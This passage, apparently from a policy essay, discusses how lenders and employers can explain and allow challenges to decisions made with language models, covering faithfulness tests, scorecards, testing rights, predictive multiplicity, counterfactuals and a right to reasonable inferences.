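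The instruction also mattered. Telling three small models to state exactly what the person should change brought no improvement, and when Arunkumar followed their advice exactly, it led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time. Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal raised the share with recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had room to improve.

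Arunkumar generated the cases by combining facts, so his percentages do not describe real applicants. Unlike his rules, credit scores also let a strength offset a weakness. In the invented loan case, correcting the income label alone is enough. But a lender that refuses anyone with either of two labels would create the problem Arunkumar describes. A person with both labels who disproved one would still be refused, so she would need to know about the other.

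### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender that wants to check its explanations also has to choose a test, and the established tests can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues analyse why in a theoretical paper that includes no experiments on language models. Two of the tests measure how a score changes when software edits the input. Sufficiency keeps only the features an explanation cites, and the explanation rates better the more of the score remains. Comprehensiveness deletes those features, and the explanation rates better the more the score falls.

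An invented version of the applicant's chat shows how they conflict. Suppose her risk score rises by 6 if she mentions being between contracts, mixing up a date, or both, and by 4 if she mentions sleeping badly. She mentions all three, so her score is 10. One draft letter gives "between contracts" as the reason, and another gives the remark about sleep.

| | "Between contracts" | The remark about sleep |
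|---|---|---|
| Score if only this remark is kept | 6 | 4 |
| Score if only this remark is deleted | 10 | 6 |

The first letter does better on sufficiency because "between contracts" preserves more of the score. The second does better on comprehensiveness because deleting "between contracts" changes nothing while the mixed-up date remains. Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but that the word "faithful" does not determine which claim. The explanation's purpose has to determine that.

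They apply this to the method for adverse action notices that Wells Fargo researchers proposed, described earlier. The method takes the gap between the applicant's score and an approved profile's score and divides it among the factors. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit use figure alone would remove all 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

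Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail if either factor were enough to add the whole 4. Correcting one would then change nothing, and the notice might mention neither. Regulation B does not require either method. Shanklin and colleagues find firmer legal support for comparing applicants with people who only just passed, whereas the bank's researchers illustrated their method with a much stronger profile. A lender can therefore defend its choice of comparison on legal grounds, but it needs another justification for how it treats interacting factors.

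### Leaving the decision to a scorecard

A lender can avoid many of these problems by using the language model only to extract facts from the chat that a document could confirm, such as the date one contract ended and the date the next begins. The assistant shows these facts to the applicant, who corrects any mistakes. A scorecard then determines the decision, and ordinary software lists the factors that lowered her score the most.

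On the invented scorecard used earlier, she had 74 points and needed 80. If the lender dropped the health label and scored a signed twelve-month contract as regular contract work, she would have 85 points and get the loan. If the lender still refused her, it could state its reasons exactly.

The conflict over interactions would disappear too. When a score is a plain sum, replacing one factor changes the total by the same amount whatever the other factors are, so the bank's method and changing one factor at a time produce the same ranking. The lender would still have to decide which applicants to compare her with.

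Arunkumar has the closest evidence that this design helps with explanations. When he gave three small models the complete list of reasons calculated from the rules, 95% of their explanations gave recourse. He concludes that explanations of eligibility decisions should come from the rules used to make those decisions. However, the models received the facts already organized, so his experiment does not show how accurately a model would extract them from a chat.

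The design also has drawbacks. The lender gives up any predictive information in the rest of the conversation, and some lenders will not want to. A lender can also bring the old problem back by defining "mentions of stress" as a fact to extract, since the number of mentions can be checked against a transcript. The applicant's savings at another bank would still not count if the scorecard had no field for them. She would know the true reason for the refusal, but she might still need a person to consider the savings.

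### The reasons that people give

People can also give reasons that don't reflect what influenced their decisions, so a model's explanations are fairly compared with those of a loan officer or recruiter. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than CVs with Black-sounding names. Employers in such experiments rarely explain why they didn't call, so the result shows that names influenced their decisions but not that they gave false reasons, although an employer who did give a reason would be unlikely to mention the name.

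The researchers describe their effects, of 2 to 5 percentage points, as smaller than this, but the two figures are on different scales. If 6% of one group and 9% of another got a callback, the gap would be 50% in relative terms but only 3 percentage points. The comparison therefore does not show that language models are less biased than employers were.

People and models also differ in how others can check them. An officer can answer follow-up questions, and her notes may show what she noticed at the time. But an inspector cannot test her by changing one sentence of an application and having her judge it afresh, because she will remember the first version. The inspector can run this test on a model as often as necessary, provided the lender has kept the transcript, the instructions and the model itself. However, a prejudiced officer affects only the people whose files she handles, while a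 lender that uses one model for every application repeats any hidden preference in all of them.

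## Proposals for contesting a decision without a reliable explanation

Even if the lender could explain its refusal perfectly, the applicant would know only that the label "unstable income" had decided the outcome. She still could not check whether the same facts, worded differently, would have produced that label, or whether an equally good model would have approved her. Researchers have proposed four ways to give her more than an explanation. None appears to have been fully enacted into law anywhere.

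### A right to test the decision

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes explaining a decision from contesting it. An explanation tells a person why a company made a decision, and the company chooses what to include. To contest the decision, she needs evidence she can examine herself to judge whether it was correct. Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, get reasons but no evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, face a reviewer who follows no standards, or win without the company correcting anything. Laws on explanations mostly deal with the lack of reasons.

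Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those without such evidence succeeded in one of 11. Among those with evidence, the quality of the company's explanation made almost no difference. In four cases people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four failed.

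These figures do not show that access to evidence causes plaintiffs to win. Stewart accepts that lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and that judges may order more disclosure when a claim already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which people with strong cases can usually do anyway. One researcher did all the coding, and the paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases without access. Fairness is the better argument for the proposal, because a person who cannot get evidence loses before anyone considers whether she was right.

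Under the proposal, a refused person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the score, its margin of error and her ranking each time, but not how the model works. The company would have to use the model version that made the decision and keep logs for three years. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her. If a change that should not matter turned a refusal into an approval, or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, the company would have to justify the difference. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71.

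The loan applicant could submit a version of her chat rewritten in formal English. In the hypothetical test described earlier, that rewrite usually removed the "unstable income" label. She would then have grounds for an appeal, and the lender would have to explain why her tone is relevant to repayment.

She might not think of trying this, though. Stewart wants regulators to draw up standard sets of changes that companies would run automatically, but the suggested set for lending covers changes to things like names, address formats and ways of stating income. Only the set for content moderation includes switching between formal and casual wording. The limit of 50 tests is also low for a language model, whose output varies between runs. The earlier test of five transcripts took 100 runs. A regulator could solve this by applying the limit to versions instead of runs.

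The main objection is that applicants would use the tests to learn which words get a loan. Stewart replies that 50 tests explore less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system, and that US civil rights groups have tested landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. This is convincing for one applicant, but less so for thousands who pool their results online, and Stewart's proposal would need software to detect them. Companies could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as in emissions fraud. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with changes the company does not expect.

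### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues treat contesting as the counterpart of recourse and ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a refusal by its own standards. They argue that the usual explanations cannot provide this evidence. Using 1,000 German loan records, they built a model that refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money should not help, so one of the two answers is probably wrong. But the wrong one may be the approval, so an explanation based on this inconsistency does not show that the refusal should be reversed.

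Their alternative relies on the fact that a lender could have built many different models. Retraining its model from a different random starting point may produce one that is just as accurate overall but scores some people differently. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when such models reach opposite decisions about the same person. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this gives the person grounds for a challenge, because the lender has no better reason to trust one model than another.

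Suppose the lender trains ten equally accurate models, including the one it uses, and lends only above 0.80. The applicant's scores are:

0.74, 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.85

Six of the ten models refuse her and four approve her, so at least four are wrong whichever decision is right. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, if a share q of the models approves someone, the chance of error is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q.

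It is easy to read too much into this number. It describes how reliable the lender's method is for someone like her, and is not the probability that her refusal was a mistake. It also ignores which way most of the models lean, as three refused applicants show:

| Refused applicant | Models that approve | Models that refuse | Minimum chance that a random model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant above | 4 | 6 | 40% |
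| A second applicant | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| A third applicant | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The second applicant has the strongest case of the three because the lender happened to use the only model that refuses her, yet she gets the same figure as the third applicant. Refused applicants should therefore see how many models approve them and how many refuse them. The lender should also draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the applicant's file, because it could otherwise choose models that agree with its decision.

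Agreement among the ten models proves less than disagreement, because models trained on the same records and given the same labels can share a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the recorded information is correct. If the file wrongly says "unstable income", all ten models may refuse her.

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training several models costs money, especially if each has to meet fairness rules. But they argue that the right to contest means little without the evidence these models provide, and that a lender unable to produce it perhaps should not automate the decision. Ten versions of a small scoring model would be cheap to train, but few lenders could retrain the language model that reads the chat. A harder objection is that models will always disagree about people near the threshold, and a lender has to draw the line somewhere. Approving everyone on whom its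 models disagree would amount to lowering its standards. The lender could instead send those cases to human review, which Colorado's new law already requires where commercially reasonable, and the reviewer could consider the signed contract.

They also argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already entitle people to this information. That reading is hard to support after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the court required companies to explain the procedure "actually applied", which would not include the nine models a lender never used.

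### Counterfactuals for objecting instead of adapting

A counterfactual explanation that helps someone adapt is often useless for objecting. Huang and Grote point out that an objection often depends on a factor that the person cannot change and that should not have counted. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is useless as advice but a strong basis for a complaint. A company that always discloses the easiest change to make would rarely disclose that explanation.

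Checking one characteristic at a time is not enough. A hiring system might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if the company changed only her race or only her gender, but accept her if it changed both. Three characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also help when a label is true but misleading. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. The prediction presumably reflects the link between vegan diets and low iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so he can explain why the pattern does not apply to him. Similarly, the loan applicant could accept that her income varies and show that she keeps a year's expenses in savings.

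Deleting the health label would not reverse the refusal, so she could go through every single change that would reverse it and never find the label, even if using the label was illegal.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own "what if" questions to the model several times, with help from a caseworker who knows the system and the law. The most serious difficulty is that people may not know what to ask. Kyle Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he may not have realised that it mattered to a personality test. A caseworker could make that connection but would be expensive. Companies would also have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers can expose the model or other people's data. Huang and Grote concede the expense but do not say how much would be acceptable. They reply that the main alternative, having independent institutions check models for safety,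 gives the individual no say in her own case.

### Justifying an inference before using it

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed in 2019 that companies should have to justify certain inferences before using them on a large scale, whereas the other proposals begin after a refusal. Their "right to reasonable inferences" would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Both of the applicant's labels would qualify, even if a loan officer made the final decision. The company would have to defend its data, the relevance of the inference and the reliability of the company's methods.

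They found a precedent in a 2010 German rule on credit scoring, since repealed. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and it banned predictions based only on someone's address.

Under such a right, the lender would have to defend the label "possible depression" before any applicant started a chat. It would struggle to justify the intrusion if it disclosed that the label came from remarks about sleep, that only 32% of its flags were right, and that the label rarely changed a decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the harm to be proportionate to the benefit, and they do not want the company alone to judge whether it is. A label that failed this test would never enter the applicant's file.

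If the label passed, she could object and send further information, but the lender would not have to change its mind. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept this because they want companies to remain free to form their own judgements. A lender with a good general justification could therefore read her invoices and refuse her again.

The reliability requirement is also ambiguous for traits that nobody can verify. A lender cannot measure how often "introvert" is correct, but it might show that people with the label repay less often. The label would then reliably predict repayment, though it would perhaps be meaningless as a description of the person. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter and Mittelstadt call for minimum testing thresholds before and after deployment. These thresholds would have to specify which kind of reliability the company must prove.

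Some philosophers argue that such inferences do not violate privacy, because someone who willingly shares a fact gives up any privacy claim over what follows from it. But depression does not follow from sleeping badly, and the lender has only guessed. The objection also does not address the demand that inferences be relevant and reliable. A legal criticism is that part of the right may be redundant, since the GDPR's right to correction may already cover some opinions, as Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge.

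Since 2019, the EU's Court of Justice has strengthened people's rights over sensitive inferences, credit scores and explanations, but mostly rights that apply after a company has made the inference. The AI Act comes closer to requiring justification in advance. Its rules for high-risk systems will require documentation of a system's accuracy before it goes on the market, but they do not apply until December 2027 and give applicants no right to dispute the documents. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, dropped the duty to assess risks and exempted opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

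### Who has to prove what

| Proposal | Burden of proof | Records the company would need | Traits nobody can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rights (Stewart) | She shows that an irrelevant change alters the result, then the company must justify it | The model version and test logs, for three years | She can show that a label is inconsistent, but not that a consistent label is false |
| Disagreement among models (Freiesleben and colleagues) | The company produces the comparison, and she argues from it | Training data, comparison models and her file | She can challenge the prediction about repayment without disproving the label |
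| Counterfactuals she chooses (Huang and Grote) | She has to find the error | The original model and her file | She can dispute the label's relevance |
| Reasonable inferences (Wachter and Mittelstadt) | The company justifies the inference in advance, and she has to persuade it afterwards | The justification and test results | The company may have to drop the label, unless predicting repayment is enough |

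Only Stewart sets out record-keeping rules in detail, and the other entries in that column follow from how the proposals would work. A lender that rents its language model may be unable to rerun a decision once the supplier retires the model. Under Stewart's proposal, being unable to rerun the decision would count against the lender, giving it a reason to negotiate for continued access or to use a model whose files it holds.

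Keeping the evidence also means keeping the chat. The applicant may want the lender to delete her remark about sleep, but without it she could not show how the model inferred "possible depression". Under the GDPR, she can ask a company to keep data she needs for a legal claim and stop using it for anything else. The lender could then store the transcript for the dispute without using it for scoring again.
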